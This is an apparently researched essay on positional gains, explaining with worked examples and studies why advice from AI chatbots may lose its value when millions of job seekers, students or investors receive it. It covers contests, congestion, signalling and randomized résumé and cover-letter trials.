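# Positional gains that vanish when millions receive the same AI advice

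## What a positional gain is, and how individual gains can add up to nothing

A positional gain is a benefit that a person gets by moving ahead of other people who want the same thing. A better application can win someone a job without creating a new one, in which case the person who would otherwise have been hired doesn't get it. Advice on how to get hired, enter a university, find a partner or profit from a trade often produces gains that are at least partly positional. The obvious way to judge such advice is with an outcome score, which rates it by what later happened to the people who received it, such as whether they found work, what they earned or whether the university admitted them. If only a few people had the advice, a high score doesn't show what would happen if a million did.

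The fallacy of composition is the inference that what holds for a part must hold for the whole. Anyone who assumes that a million people would do as well as a few by following the same advice commits this fallacy. One person who stands up at a concert sees the stage better, but when the whole audience stands, hardly anyone sees better than before, children see nothing, and everyone is less comfortable.

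Advice that works for one person sometimes works for everyone, which makes advice hard to judge. An umbrella keeps one person dry and would still do so if the whole city carried umbrellas. Leaving at seven to beat the traffic works for one driver but fails if every driver does it. Both tips look good when tested on a single person.

### Limited places, and satisfaction that depends on rank

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), a book about why economic growth disappoints people who have already met their basic needs. *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), the Harvard Crimson's review of the book, compared the problem to a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe for a better view and soon everyone is on tiptoe. Hirsch contrasted a material economy, where output per worker can keep rising, with a positional economy of things "scarce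 in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or prone to crowding. He never gave a concise definition, so Tyssedal (2025) drew one from the book in *What is a positional good?*, defining positional goods as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least without a loss of quality, and at least in the short or medium term. Examples include Old Master paintings, beautiful landscapes and leadership jobs.

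Hirsch described three things that can happen when too many people want such a good. It may get crowded, as when a new suburb cuts an older one off from the countryside. Its price may rise until only the richest can afford it, as he said of leisure land. Or, as with leadership jobs, screening may get harder, so people spend more years in education than their predecessors did to reach the same posts. Advice is most like the case of jobs. If three attractive jobs are open, they go to the three applicants with the best qualifications, and improving everybody's qualifications still leaves three jobs.

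Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, uses Hirsch's term differently, for goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with others of the same kind. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank (2005) reports that most people, given a choice between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000, take the smaller house. Given a choice between four weeks of vacation where others have six and two weeks where others have one, most take the four weeks. Housing is therefore a positional good in Frank's sense, and vacation time is much less of one.

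Frank also writes about positional externalities. An externality is an effect of one person's action on people who had no part in the decision, such as smoke from a factory. It is positional when someone's purchase changes the standard against which other people's possessions are compared. In *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, Frank (2004) gives the example of a group of job candidates, some of whom start wearing expensive tailored suits. The others now make a weaker impression, so they buy expensive suits too. Every candidate ends up with the same chance as before but has paid for a suit. AI-polished cover letters create most of the same problem.

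The word "positional" thus covers two situations. In the first, places are limited. An applicant may want only a salary and have no interest in beating anyone, but she still has to compete if there are only ten jobs. In the second, satisfaction itself depends on rank, as when a homeowner grows less content because the neighbours have built a bigger house, even though her own hasn't changed. Tyssedal argues that limited places are enough to cause wasteful competition, even among people who don't care about status. Frank's view is closer to this than the two definitions suggest, because he attributes the waste less to envy than to the rewards for keeping up. For example, a family that spends less on housing than others do gets a worse school.

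Gains in jobs, university places and trades are positional mainly because places are limited, and less because people compare themselves with others. The distinction still affects what an outcome score can detect. A count of hires will show a lost job. But if advice raises everyone's pay by 5%, a record of earnings will show the full gain, even if people who judge their pay against their colleagues' feel no richer.

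A model can give the same advice to any number of people, but what they want the advice for is scarce. Education is similar. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift count it as positional because its value to a person depends on where that person stands relative to others. But education is rarely purely competitive. In *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on*, an essay on his father's book, Donald Hirsch points out that education helps some people get ahead of others and also, if the arguments about "knowledge economies" are right, makes whole economies more productive. AI advice plausibly does both, and we would need to find out how much it does of each.

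### Splitting the gain

Let *p* be the share advised, the fraction of competitors in a market who receive the advice. Let *d* be 1 for a person who has the advice and 0 for a person who does not. Y(d,p) is the average outcome for people with advice status *d* when a share *p* of the market has the advice. Y(0,0) is the average outcome before the advice existed, Y(1,0) is the average outcome for someone who has it when almost nobody else does, and Y(1,1) is the average outcome when everyone has it.

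Three quantities follow:

- The **low-share gain** is Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), what a person gains from advice that almost nobody else has.
- The **absolute part**, or full-adoption effect, is Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), the average change when everyone has the advice, compared with nobody having it.
- The **positional part** is Y(1,0) − Y(1,1), the portion of the low-share gain that disappears at full adoption.

The absolute part and the positional part always add up to the low-share gain, because the two Y(1,1) terms cancel. But either part can be negative or larger than the whole gain. If the positional part is larger than the low-share gain, everyone ends up worse off than if the advice had never existed, as when everyone at a concert stands, sees no better, and gets sore feet. The positional part is negative when people who follow the advice are better off if others follow it too. Donald Hirsch mentions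 hygiene as knowledge that does good by spreading, and a person who washes her hands is safer when the people around her also wash theirs.

The notation reduces other people to the share who have the advice, and leaves out which people they are. It also requires a boundary around "the market", which is easy to draw for ten vacancies at one firm but much harder for dating in a large city.

### One hundred applicants, ten jobs

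Take 100 equally good applicants for 10 jobs. With no advice, each has a 10% chance. Now suppose that advice doubles a person's weight in the draw, as if she held two tickets where others hold one. Under proportional shares, an applicant's chance is ten times her own weight divided by the total weight of all the applicants. (A literal draw, in which each winner leaves the pool before the next ticket comes out, gives slightly different figures: about 17.5% for the advised below instead of 18.2%.)

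If 10 applicants get the advice, their combined weight is 20 and the other 90 people add 90, for a total of 110. An advised applicant now has a chance of 10 × 2/110, or about 18.2%, while an unadvised one has 10 × 1/110, or about 9.1%.

A researcher who ran this as an individual trial, assigning advice at random and comparing advised with unadvised applicants in the same market, would report a benefit of 9.1 percentage points. But the advised applicants' chance of a job rose by only 8.2 points, from 10% to 18.2%. The remaining 0.9 points come from displacement, a loss to people without the advice caused by others having it. The comparison group's chance fell from 10% to 9.1%, and the researcher's subtraction counts that harm as a benefit. Across the whole market, gains and losses cancel exactly, because the 10 advised applicants gain about 0.82 of a job between them and the other 90 lose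 the same amount.

When all 100 people get the advice, the total weight is 200 and each person's chance is 10 × 2/200, which is back to 10%. When a fraction p of them get it, the chances are 20/(1 + p) percent with the advice and 10/(1 + p) percent without it.

| Share advised | Chance with advice | Chance without advice | Gap a trial would find | Gain of the advised over the original 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
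| Almost nobody | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 10% | 18.2% | 9.1% | 9.1 points | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 6.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 90% | 10.5% | 5.3% | 5.3 points | 0.5 points |
| Everyone but one holdout | 10.0% | 5.0% | 5.0 points | almost 0 |

The absolute part is zero, so the whole low-share gain of 10 points is positional. The column of gaps is troubling because it never gets near zero. Even when 99 applicants have the advice, the last holdout would double her chance by taking it. Each applicant therefore has a good reason to follow advice that does nothing for applicants as a group, and a researcher who ran an individual trial in this saturated market would still find an effect of 5 points. A bigger trial would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely. It helps to compare markets with different shares of advised applicants, as a Danish trial of job-search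 advice did to look for displacement. Estimating the absolute and positional parts from real data takes further assumptions.

The total gain is exactly zero only if the number of jobs stays at ten. Hirsch called competition for positional goods a zero-sum game, but Tyssedal objects that this is only roughly true when supply is nearly, rather than absolutely, fixed. Employers sometimes leave a vacancy open because no application impressed them. Suppose that when everyone has the advice, applications improve enough for employers to fill 12 jobs instead of 10. Everyone then has a 12% chance, so 2 points of the individual gain are absolute and 8 are positional. A trial that gave the advice to very few individual applicants would still produce the same result as before.

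The time spent following the advice counts against any gains. If it takes each applicant a day, full adoption in the ten-job version uses 100 days of work and produces no extra hires. Hirsch thought this kind of waste was typical of positional competition, and an outcome score that counts only hires would leave it out. The example also assumes that the applicants are equally good, so it makes no difference who gets hired. If they weren't, advice could change how well the people hired fit their jobs without changing how many are hired.

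### One adviser for very many people

Interview coaches and stock tips existed long before AI, and so did the worry that a tip stops working once many people know it. But a human coach has limited hours and charges for them, so only a small share of competitors learned any one coach's methods. Someone who paid for coaching got help that most of her rivals lacked. A chatbot gives the same help to each additional person at almost no cost, so the share of competitors who receive it can rise quickly, and people who would have used many separate advisers now use the same one.

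*What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that work once spread across many consultants now falls to the same handful of models. It relies largely on an analogy with a television series in which most of humanity joins a single mind, so it is better as a statement of the worry than as evidence for it. It also doesn't distinguish the wide use of AI advice from the similarity of that advice, though either can occur without the other. Wide use alone can wipe out an advantage, as in the 100-applicant example, even if every applicant receives differently worded help. Similar answers add crowding among the advised, in which people hurt one another by making the same choice, such as applying to the same employer.

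Kahan (2026), in *Google, Behind You*, reported for the Israeli news site ynet that OpenAI's ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly active users. Practical guidance is now their most common request. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports, from usage data OpenAI released in October 2026, that guidance made up 28.1% of consumer requests in September. OpenAI got its figures by automatically sorting a million requests a month from adults.

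That percentage counts requests, so it can't be converted into a number of people, and it is only a rough measure of competitive advice. "Practical guidance" includes tutoring, fitness questions and home repairs, and much of that is advice of the umbrella kind. It also probably excludes requests to improve a cover letter, which would fall under writing, another 21.4% of requests.

Wide use also makes it hard to observe what happens without AI advice. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use AI chatbots, including roughly one in four who do so daily. A US researcher who recruits an "unadvised" comparison group today may well include people who recently asked a chatbot for advice.

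Small tests can mislead a company choosing what its model should recommend. A company with a billion users can try a tip on ten thousand of them, scattered over many job markets, and barely affect any one market. Suppose it tests two tips. An application tip doubles a person's weight in the draw, as above, for a gain of 10 points. A vacancy tip steers people towards posts that would otherwise stay empty, and adds 3 points however many people follow it. The application tip has much higher outcome scores in the test, but its gain disappears when everyone receives it, while the vacancy tip still adds 3 points.

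## Theory: four ways a gain disappears as more people follow the advice

A tip that doubles an applicant's weight in a draw for ten jobs gives no advantage once every applicant follows it, because there are still only ten jobs. Gains can also disappear when the number of places isn't fixed. A recommended occupation can fill up with newcomers, employers can stop trusting polished letters, and buyers who act on a stock tip can push up the price they pay. The cause determines who ends up with the lost gain and what data would show that it is gone.

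### Contests with a fixed number of winners

Applicants cannot all rise in rank, so if every applicant spends an amount *c* on preparing, the average applicant ends up worse off by exactly *c*.

Suppose 100 applicants enter a draw for ten jobs, each worth $10,000 to whoever gets it, and any applicant can double their weight in the draw by spending $300 on preparation. The first applicant to prepare raises their chance from 10% to about 20%, a gain worth about $1,000. The last raises theirs from about 5% to 10%, which is still worth about $500, so everyone prepares. Each applicant then has the original 10% chance and $300 less, and the group has spent $30,000 competing for the same ten jobs.

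Cheaper preparation can leave applicants worse off. At a cost of $700, applicants stop choosing to prepare once about 43% have done so, because the extra chance that preparation gives them is then worth only $700. Every applicant, prepared or not, nets $700, down from $1,000. If the cost falls to $500, they may all prepare, and each nets $500. Further price cuts help the group only below $500, and when preparation is free nobody loses anything. This result may not apply to AI, even though AI costs very little per person, because the example assumes that everyone who prepares does the same fixed amount.

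Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied lobbying, analysed contests in which people can always spend more. He was interested in rent-seeking, which is spending to capture income instead of producing anything, as when firms compete for a government-granted monopoly. In the basic formula, a contestant's chance of winning is her spending divided by total spending. Corchón's *The theory of contests* illustrates this with two political parties buying advertising. If a contestant spends *x* and the total is *X*, another dollar raises her chance by (*X* − *x*)/*X*². She stops when that increase, multiplied by the value of the prize *V*, is worth one dollar. With *N* identical contestants, each therefore spends *V*(*N* − 1)/*N*², and together they spend *V*(*N* − 1)/*N*.

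Two contestants competing for a $1,000 prize spend $250 each, or half its value in total. Ten contestants spend $90 each, or $900 in total, and a hundred spend $9.90 each, or $990. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison, in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, describe the extreme case, in which contestants together spend as much as the prize is worth.

In Tullock's contest, a tool that halves the effort needed for each unit of preparation saves no effort overall, because contestants prepare twice as much. Whether AI reduces the wasted effort therefore depends on whether preparation has a limit, as it does for a form with a few short boxes but not for a research portfolio. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) applies this reasoning to research assistants who want places on doctoral programmes. A professor who uses AI to increase an assistant's visible output lowers every other candidate's odds,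 so choices that make sense for each professor leave the group worse off.

To identify a contest in data, a researcher would need to count the total places available as well as how many advised people win them. If total hires stay the same as a larger share of applicants gets the advice, and those without it do worse, the advised are taking jobs from their rivals. To measure the waste, the researcher would also need to record the hours and money that both successful and unsuccessful applicants spend.

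### Congestion in a recommended occupation

A job seeker's chance of an offer depends on tightness, the number of vacancies divided by the amount of search effort aimed at them. Advice can change tightness by moving people between occupations, and this can raise or lower the total number of hires, whereas in a pure contest the total is fixed.

Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work, 800 in office administration and 200 in elderly care. Each occupation has 300 vacancies, the pay is the same, and everyone could do either job. Each person applies to one random vacancy in the occupation they are searching in, and each employer with any applicants hires one. Because nobody coordinates, some vacancies attract several people and others attract none. In an occupation with *S* seekers and *V* vacancies, the share of vacancies with no applicant is about e^(−*S*/*V*), so employers make about *V*(1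 − e^(−*S*/*V*)) hires.

Tightness starts at 1.5 in care, where a seeker has a 73.0% chance of a job, and at 0.375 in office work, where the chance is 34.9%. So an adviser would sensibly tell an office seeker to try care, and the first person to follow the tip raises their chance by 38.1 percentage points. The table shows what happens when more of the 800 follow it.

| Office seekers who move to care | Chance in care | Chance in office work | Total hires |
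|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 73.0% | 34.9% | 425 |
| 300 | 48.7% | 48.7% | 487 |
| 600 | 34.9% | 73.0% | 425 |
| All 800 | 28.9% | almost 100% for anyone who stayed | 289 |

The tip increases total hires only up to a point. When 300 people move, employers make 62 more hires, because fewer people compete for the same office jobs and fewer care vacancies go unfilled. When all 800 move, 300 office jobs stay empty and total hires fall by 136. For the people who received the tip, the low-share gain is 38.1 points, the absolute part is −6.0 and the positional part is 44.1. The 200 people who were already looking for care work and received no advice do worst, as their chance of being hired falls from 73.0% to 28.9%.

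In the ten-job contest, the last holdout still had a good reason to join in, but here she should stay where she is because she would be almost the only applicant for 300 office jobs. An individual trial in this saturated market would show that the advice does enormous harm, though the same trial a year earlier would have shown a large benefit.

Advice to send more applications has a similar problem. Birinci, See and Wee model a labour market in which each job seeker can apply for several jobs. More applications help people find work, but greater congestion and pickier job seekers offset part of that gain. Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria show that applicants on a matching platform may waste effort on applications that employers never read, while employers may waste time screening people who have already accepted another job.

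An application can also show a university how much a student wants a place. It shows much less when the student applies to fifty universities than when they can apply to only five. *Signal to noise in matching markets* (Weinberg and Zou, 2016) uses this to explain how easier applications can leave both students and colleges worse off.

A shared forecast can defeat itself, just as a shared job tip can. In the El Farol problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur posed in 1994, 100 people enjoy going to a bar only if fewer than 60 of them turn up. If they all trust a forecast of a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, while a forecast of a crowd leaves it empty if they all trust it.

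Braess's paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968, shows that adding an option can hurt everyone. In one example, 4,000 drivers split evenly between two routes. Each route has a wide section that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow section that takes one minute for every 100 cars, so the trip lasts 65 minutes. Then a shortcut that takes no time opens between the two narrow sections. Every driver takes it, so each narrow section now takes 40 minutes and the trip lasts 80. A driver who went back to her old route would need 85 minutes.

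Congestion would show up in counts of applicants and vacancies for each occupation or employer over time. Success rates would fall where the advice sends people, and places would go unfilled where those people used to apply. A researcher who looks only at the recommended occupation will miss the unfilled places.

### Signals that cost less to imitate

A signal is something an evaluator can observe, such as a well-tailored letter, and uses to infer something she can't observe, such as ability. Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how education could raise a person's wage even if it taught nothing, as long as able people found it easier to get than others did.

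Suppose that being judged strong is worth $1,000 to an applicant, and that the employer asks for samples of work. Each page takes effort worth $100 to a weak applicant and $50 to a strong one. If the employer treats anyone who sends ten pages as strong, weak applicants don't bother, because the effort would cancel out the whole $1,000 gain. Strong applicants send ten pages and come out $500 ahead. The employer can tell the two groups apart, but strong applicants lose half their gain to the effort of proving they are strong.

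Now suppose a tool halves everyone's cost per page. Ten pages would cost a weak applicant only $500, so the employer has to ask for 20, and strong applicants spend $500 as before. Suppose instead that the tool helps weak applicants more, so a page costs them $50 and costs strong applicants $40. The employer again has to ask for 20 pages, which cost a strong applicant $800. Strong applicants are then $300 worse off, even though each page costs everyone less than it did without the tool.

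Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, derive a formula for this loss over a continuous range of abilities. Under standard assumptions, signalling uses up a share β/(β + σ) of what people would gain if they could prove their ability without effort. Here β measures how steeply rewards rise with perceived ability, and σ measures how quickly signalling gets easier as ability rises. In the textbook case both equal 1, and the loss is 50%. Making signals easier for everyone in the same proportion leaves the share unchanged, as does raising the stakes. But a tool that halved σ would raise the loss from a half to two thirds. There is some reason to expect AI to lower σ, since language models improved the cover letters of weaker applicants most in the field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026).

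Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, adds a company that sells the tool and asks whether society spends more or less on signalling as a result. In his model, applicants can show their ability through writing, which AI can help with, and through a supervised work trial, which it can't. In one of his numerical examples, welfare falls even though employers still identify every applicant's ability correctly.

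In the example, being judged strong instead of weak is worth 1. The work trial is too short to deter weak applicants from posing as strong by itself. It would cost them 0.45, so the writing has to cost them at least another 0.55. Each unit of writing done by hand costs a weak applicant 10 and a strong one 8. Strong applicants therefore write 0.055 units, which costs them 0.44, and spend another 0.009 on the trial. They make up 80% of applicants and the weak ones spend nothing, so the average cost is 0.3592 per applicant.

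A monopolist then starts to sell AI help. It charges as much as strong applicants are willing to pay, so a unit of writing still costs them 8 in total. A weak applicant needs only slightly more editing than a strong one, so an imitation that used to cost her 10 a unit now costs 8.008. To keep weak applicants from imitating them, strong applicants have to write about 0.0687 units, 25% more than before. Each unit uses up 7.002 in computing and editing, about 12.5% less than writing by hand. The extra writing outweighs the saving, and the average cost rises to 0.3919.

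Employers know no more than they did before. The seller earns a profit of about 0.054 per applicant in the market after development costs, while applicants lose about 0.088, for a net loss of 0.034. But a weak applicant who used the tool early, while employers still expected 0.055 units, could have passed as strong for about 0.89 and gained 0.11. That gain lasts only until employers raise the standard, and strong applicants then bear the burden of meeting it.

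Vaccari also works out a case in which computing costs 0.01 a unit instead of 7. Signalling then costs only 0.0079 per applicant if a monopolist sells the tool, but 0.3576 if rival companies sell it at cost, which is barely less than without AI. The low price under competition makes imitation so easy that strong applicants have to produce 0.554 units, ten times as much as by hand. The tool can help with only the first half unit, so they still have to prove their ability by writing the rest themselves. Competition seems more realistic than monopoly, since several companies sell similar AI help today, though the model assumes that employers can raise their standards without limit and read everything that arrives.

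Vaccari treats ability as fixed and assumes the writing is valuable only as evidence of it. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. In its model, early-career work builds skill as well as showing it, and workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. Here too, purchases by weaker workers raise the standard that stronger workers must meet. Unless AI is very cheap, the strongest workers, who buy none, work harder than they did before AI existed.

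Who gains then depends on what the submitted work is worth. If it has no market value, as with a student essay, Cetemen and Ozdenoren find that no worker gains from access to AI as long as the market can still tell workers apart. As AI becomes almost free, effort falls to zero and everyone ends up with what the weakest worker gets. But if the work is valuable in itself, as working software might be, sufficiently cheap AI leaves every worker better off. Advice to "let AI draft it" could therefore be wasteful for a course assignment but useful in a paid job.

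Signals can also become less accurate, so that the wrong people get hired. According to Vaccari's summary, Thomas Jungbauer's *Better Applications, Worse Matching* (2026) shows how applications can improve while talent is allocated less well. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, describe one way this could happen. They assume that applicants differ in how easily they can polish their materials, and that among people with similar records this skill is unrelated to ability at the job. A surgeon's skill at improving a résumé with AI, for example, needn't reflect her skill at surgery. As these differences grow, employers can learn little from the materials under any hiring rule, and the best rule comes close to choosing on credentials and work history alone.

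An employer that ignores applicants' time and effort may keep demanding materials that no longer affect its choice, and applicants can put in work worth nearly as much to them as the job itself. Qian and Yu propose admitting people with strong records directly and letting some of the others qualify through an optional report. This would spare many applicants pointless work but clearly favor people who already have a record. They also describe work by Ashlagi and colleagues (2026), in which firms rely on experience when they trust applications less, and may reject inexperienced people who would have done the job well. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about tests. It finds that strong and weak candidates look alike once AI passes a certain level of capability, but that employers can tell them apart again by using tasks that depend less on routine work.

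These models differ mainly in who benefits from AI help. If everyone can use it about equally well, employers can still identify strong applicants, but those applicants have to do more to stand out. If skill at using it varies for reasons unrelated to the job, employers become less able to identify them.

A researcher could detect the second problem, a loss of accuracy, by comparing letters or test scores with later job performance, before and after a tool spreads. Columbia Business School reports experiments in which generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled from less-skilled candidates by 4–9%. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that the correlation between letter tailoring and callbacks on Freelancer.com fell by 52%. Neither measure would show the loss in Vaccari's example, where the signal stays perfectly accurate but takes more time or money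 to produce. To detect that loss, a researcher would need data on the length of applications, the hours spent on them and what applicants pay for help.

### Prices that move when people buy

A stock tip loses its value because the people who follow it raise the price, even though anyone can buy a share and the number of winners isn't fixed. Suppose that a share trades at $100 but is correctly valued at $110. Each follower buys 100 shares, and every 1,000 followers push the price up by $1. A broker who sent the tip to 100 customers would see them gain almost $10 a share. If 5,000 people buy together at the resulting price of $105, they each gain $5 a share. With 10,000 followers, the price is $110 and nobody gains. With 15,000, the price is $115, and they all lose $5 a share when it falls back to $110.

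Much of this lost gain goes to other people, whereas an hour spent preparing for a contest is lost. People who sell at $110 receive $10 more than they would have before the tip spread. The price has also become more accurate, which may help companies and investors make better decisions. A record of the followers' earnings would leave out both the sellers' gain and any benefit from the more accurate price.

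Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices must leave some profit for the people who do research. If prices reflected everything that anyone could learn, nobody could recover the cost of learning it, so nobody would try. Suppose each buyer in the example must spend $200 on research, or $2 for each of her 100 shares. Buying is worthwhile until the price reaches $108, which takes 8,000 buyers. If AI cuts the cost of the research to $20, buying is worthwhile until the price reaches $109.80, which takes 9,800 buyers. The gain per share before research costs falls from $2 to 20 cents, and in both cases the last buyer makes nothing after those costs.

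William Sharpe showed more broadly in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991) that active investors as a group cannot beat the market. All investors together own the whole market, so before costs the average dollar earns the market's return. Passive investors, who hold a slice of everything, earn that return too. Active investors, who are everyone else, must therefore also average it before costs, and one of them can beat the market only if another falls behind. After costs, they average less. If the market returns 7% and active investors pay 1% a year in fees, they average 6%, however good their advice.

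Sharpe's arithmetic doesn't apply to all financial advice. An investor who switches from a fund charging 1% to a passive fund charging 0.1% saves 0.9 points a year in fees, even if her neighbours switch too. Part of that saving is income that fund managers lose. But if everyone switched, nobody would do the research that Grossman and Stiglitz describe, and a few people could profit by resuming it.

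To tell whether followers are competing away the gain from a tip, a researcher would need to know exactly when each follower received it, when they bought and what they paid. If the gain is being competed away, early followers should do better than late ones, and the gap between the price at publication and the price followers paid should widen as their number grows. Returns calculated from the price at publication are a poor measure of what followers earned, because most could not buy at that price.

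### When a gain survives

**Capacity expands.** Advice can keep its value if it leads someone to create more of what people are competing for. In the care example, 1,000 people compete for 300 vacancies after everyone has followed the tip. Employers would need to offer 375 vacancies to give the people who moved from office work their original 34.9% chance, and 1,500 to give everyone the 73.0% chance that made the tip attractive. Some employers could add posts quickly if they had been struggling to recruit, but a medical school that needs more teachers and hospital placements would take years to expand. Measuring this effect requires data on total places offered and filled, over a period long enough for supply to respond.

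**Matches improve.** Advice can do good without adding any places if it sends people where they are more useful. Suppose two people each produce $40,000 a year in the wrong job and would produce $60,000 in the other's job. If both follow good advice and swap, there are still only two jobs, but total output rises by half. Neither can move until the other does, so the advice is worth more when both follow it, and the positional part is negative. A count of hires would show no effect, so a researcher would have to look at pay, output or how long people stay.

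*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) provides a possible example. Placing refugees in towns that suit their skills and languages could plausibly create value without taking it from anyone else. But higher employment among refugees doesn't by itself show that total employment rose, because some of their jobs might otherwise have gone to local residents.

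**Information becomes clearer.** AI can make an application more informative as well as more polished. Qian and Yu cite research by Wiles and colleagues (2025) in which older, non-generative writing software increased hiring by making résumés clearer. An employer who can understand what applicants have done may fill a post that would have stayed empty, or choose someone better. The number of jobs limits how much applicants can gain as a group, so much of the benefit may go to employers and the people they serve.

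Evaluators can also use AI to get clearer information. In *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) built OpenAI's GPT-4 into an organisation's teacher recruitment process. Full automation raised hiring success by about 11 percentage points, a 73% improvement. Better selection could benefit pupils even if the number of teaching posts never changed. It wouldn't raise the average applicant's chance of a job, because each better candidate who gets a post takes it from somebody else. The relevant evidence is later performance and whether applicants' materials predict it more accurately than before.

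**Nobody else has a claim on the benefit.** Learning to cook or to manage a chronic illness takes nothing from anyone else who wants to do the same. Some public benefits are similar. If the law entitles every eligible family to a tax credit, a chatbot that helps a million families claim it doesn't change what the other eligible families receive, though taxpayers have to fund the payments. But if a scholarship has a fixed budget, the same help only changes who gets the money or how thinly it is spread. Total payments would show which kind of scheme it is, because they rise with the number of successful claims under the tax credit and stay flat under the scholarship.

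## Trials that advise individuals at random

Advice could help applicants without merely taking jobs from their rivals, for example by giving them clearer information. The best evidence for this comes from a trial that randomized almost half a million people individually. Such a trial can reliably show whether advised people do better than unadvised people, but not whether they do so at someone else's expense.

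### A writing tool for new jobseekers

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment on a large online marketplace where employers around the world hire freelancers. Everyone who joins writes a short profile, which serves as a résumé. Between 8 June and 14 July 2021, 480,948 people started to register, and the researchers randomly gave half of them software that underlined mistakes and suggested corrections. The software could fix a clumsy phrase, but it wasn't generative, so jobseekers still had to supply the content themselves.

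Many people never finished registering. The main analysis covers the 194,700 who wrote something in their profile and got the platform's approval. Their résumés averaged about 70 words, and those who had the software made 5% fewer errors per word.

Over the next month, employers hired 3.34% of the jobseekers with writing help and 3.09% of those without it. Jobseekers with help were therefore 8% more likely to be hired, with a margin of error from 3% to 13%. The two groups sent the same number of applications, so the help must have changed how employers responded.

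The workers with writing help also earned 10% more per hour once hired, $19.01 against $17.25. Jobseekers on the platform set their own rates, the two groups asked for about the same on average, and hardly anyone bargained, so the gap doesn't show that the software raised anyone's rate. Wiles and colleagues conclude that employers hired a different mix of people from the group with help, including more of those who charged more.

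### Clarity and signalling

Wiles and colleagues compare two explanations for why employers would prefer a better-written résumé. The "clarity view" is that good writing makes it easier to see what a jobseeker can do. An employer who can't make sense of a designer's profile may pass over someone with the right experience. The "signalling view" is that employers treat good writing as evidence of ability, much as they treat education in Spence's theory. The employer takes tidy sentences as a sign of a careful worker, so software that improves everyone's writing makes careless workers look careful.

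Both explanations predict more hires for people with the software, but if it had disguised weaker workers, some employers should have regretted their choice. Wiles and colleagues found no sign of this. Employers privately rated workers from the two groups at 8.56 and 8.63 out of ten, a difference that could easily be chance, and rehired about 8% of the workers from each. They had also paid the workers with writing help more, which should have made any disappointment easier to detect. The researchers therefore favour the explanation that the software made the workers' writing clearer.

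The ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the people hired from the group with help would have found work anyway. Only about one in 14 was hired because of the software. If those extra workers were worse than the rest, their poor ratings would barely lower the average. Applied to the average ratings above, a formula from Wiles and colleagues puts the extra workers' score at about 7.6, a full point below the others. But the margin of error is wide enough that they could have been just as good, and the researchers could show only that they were unlikely to have been as much as 2.4 points worse. The researchers also had too few professional writers to tell whether the signalling view holds for writing jobs. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, they call writing "an imperfect signal of ability", which leaves some room for signalling.

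Even if the clarity view is right, the gain may not be absolute. A clear résumé is still clear when everybody else has one, but in the researchers' own model of clarity, the gain to some workers comes entirely from others. Suppose half of all jobseekers produce $30 of work an hour and half produce $10, and employers pay people what they expect them to produce. Half of the strong workers write clear résumés and earn $30. Employers can't tell the other strong workers from the weak ones, so they pay everyone in this group $16.67.

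Then a writing tool allows 80% of the strong workers to write clearly. Those who can do so only because of the tool now earn $30 instead of $16.67. The mixed group has lost many of its strong workers, so pay there falls to $13.33. Average pay stays at $20. Employers know much more than before, but the absolute part of the gain in pay is zero for workers as a group.

Clearer résumés could still produce an absolute gain if they helped employers fill posts that would have stayed empty, but the experiment couldn't show whether this happened. Wiles and colleagues write that their results "can only describe a partial equilibrium", meaning that they show what happens to some people while the rest of the market stays roughly as it was. They add that the study "cannot speak to crowd-out effects", or displacement. They expected these effects to be small because the newcomers were competing with many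 established freelancers. They also thought that some crowd-out might be welcome if it came at the expense of established workers, since newcomers find it so hard to get started.

### Letters and pitches written with ChatGPT

*Labor market signals* found no detectable benefit to job applicants from using ChatGPT, although it can do far more to an application than correct its grammar. In spring 2024, 137 students at Tilburg and Utrecht universities in the Netherlands wrote cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT and received a ten-minute lesson in writing prompts, while the others got a lesson about LinkedIn. Two recruiters from the relevant company then graded each application without knowing that the students had worked under different conditions.

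The recruiters graded the ChatGPT group's letters somewhat higher, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The improvement was mostly in the opening and closing paragraphs. Getting an interview depended most on how clear the letter was and how well the student explained wanting the job, and ChatGPT didn't noticeably improve either. Students repeatedly asked it for help explaining their motivation, without much success. It removed more than a third of their language errors but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

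The recruiters were no more likely to say they would interview students from the ChatGPT group, but the study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Recruiters gave a high chance of an interview to 28% of the applications written without ChatGPT. An 8% improvement, like the one in the résumé experiment, would have raised that to 30%, a difference too small to detect with 137 students. The estimates are compatible with ChatGPT more than halving the odds of a high rating or more than doubling them.

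The students also weren't competing for a fixed number of interviews. Recruiters scored each application from one to five and could have given every student a five. Even a large rise in scores would therefore not have shown how many more people a company would interview.

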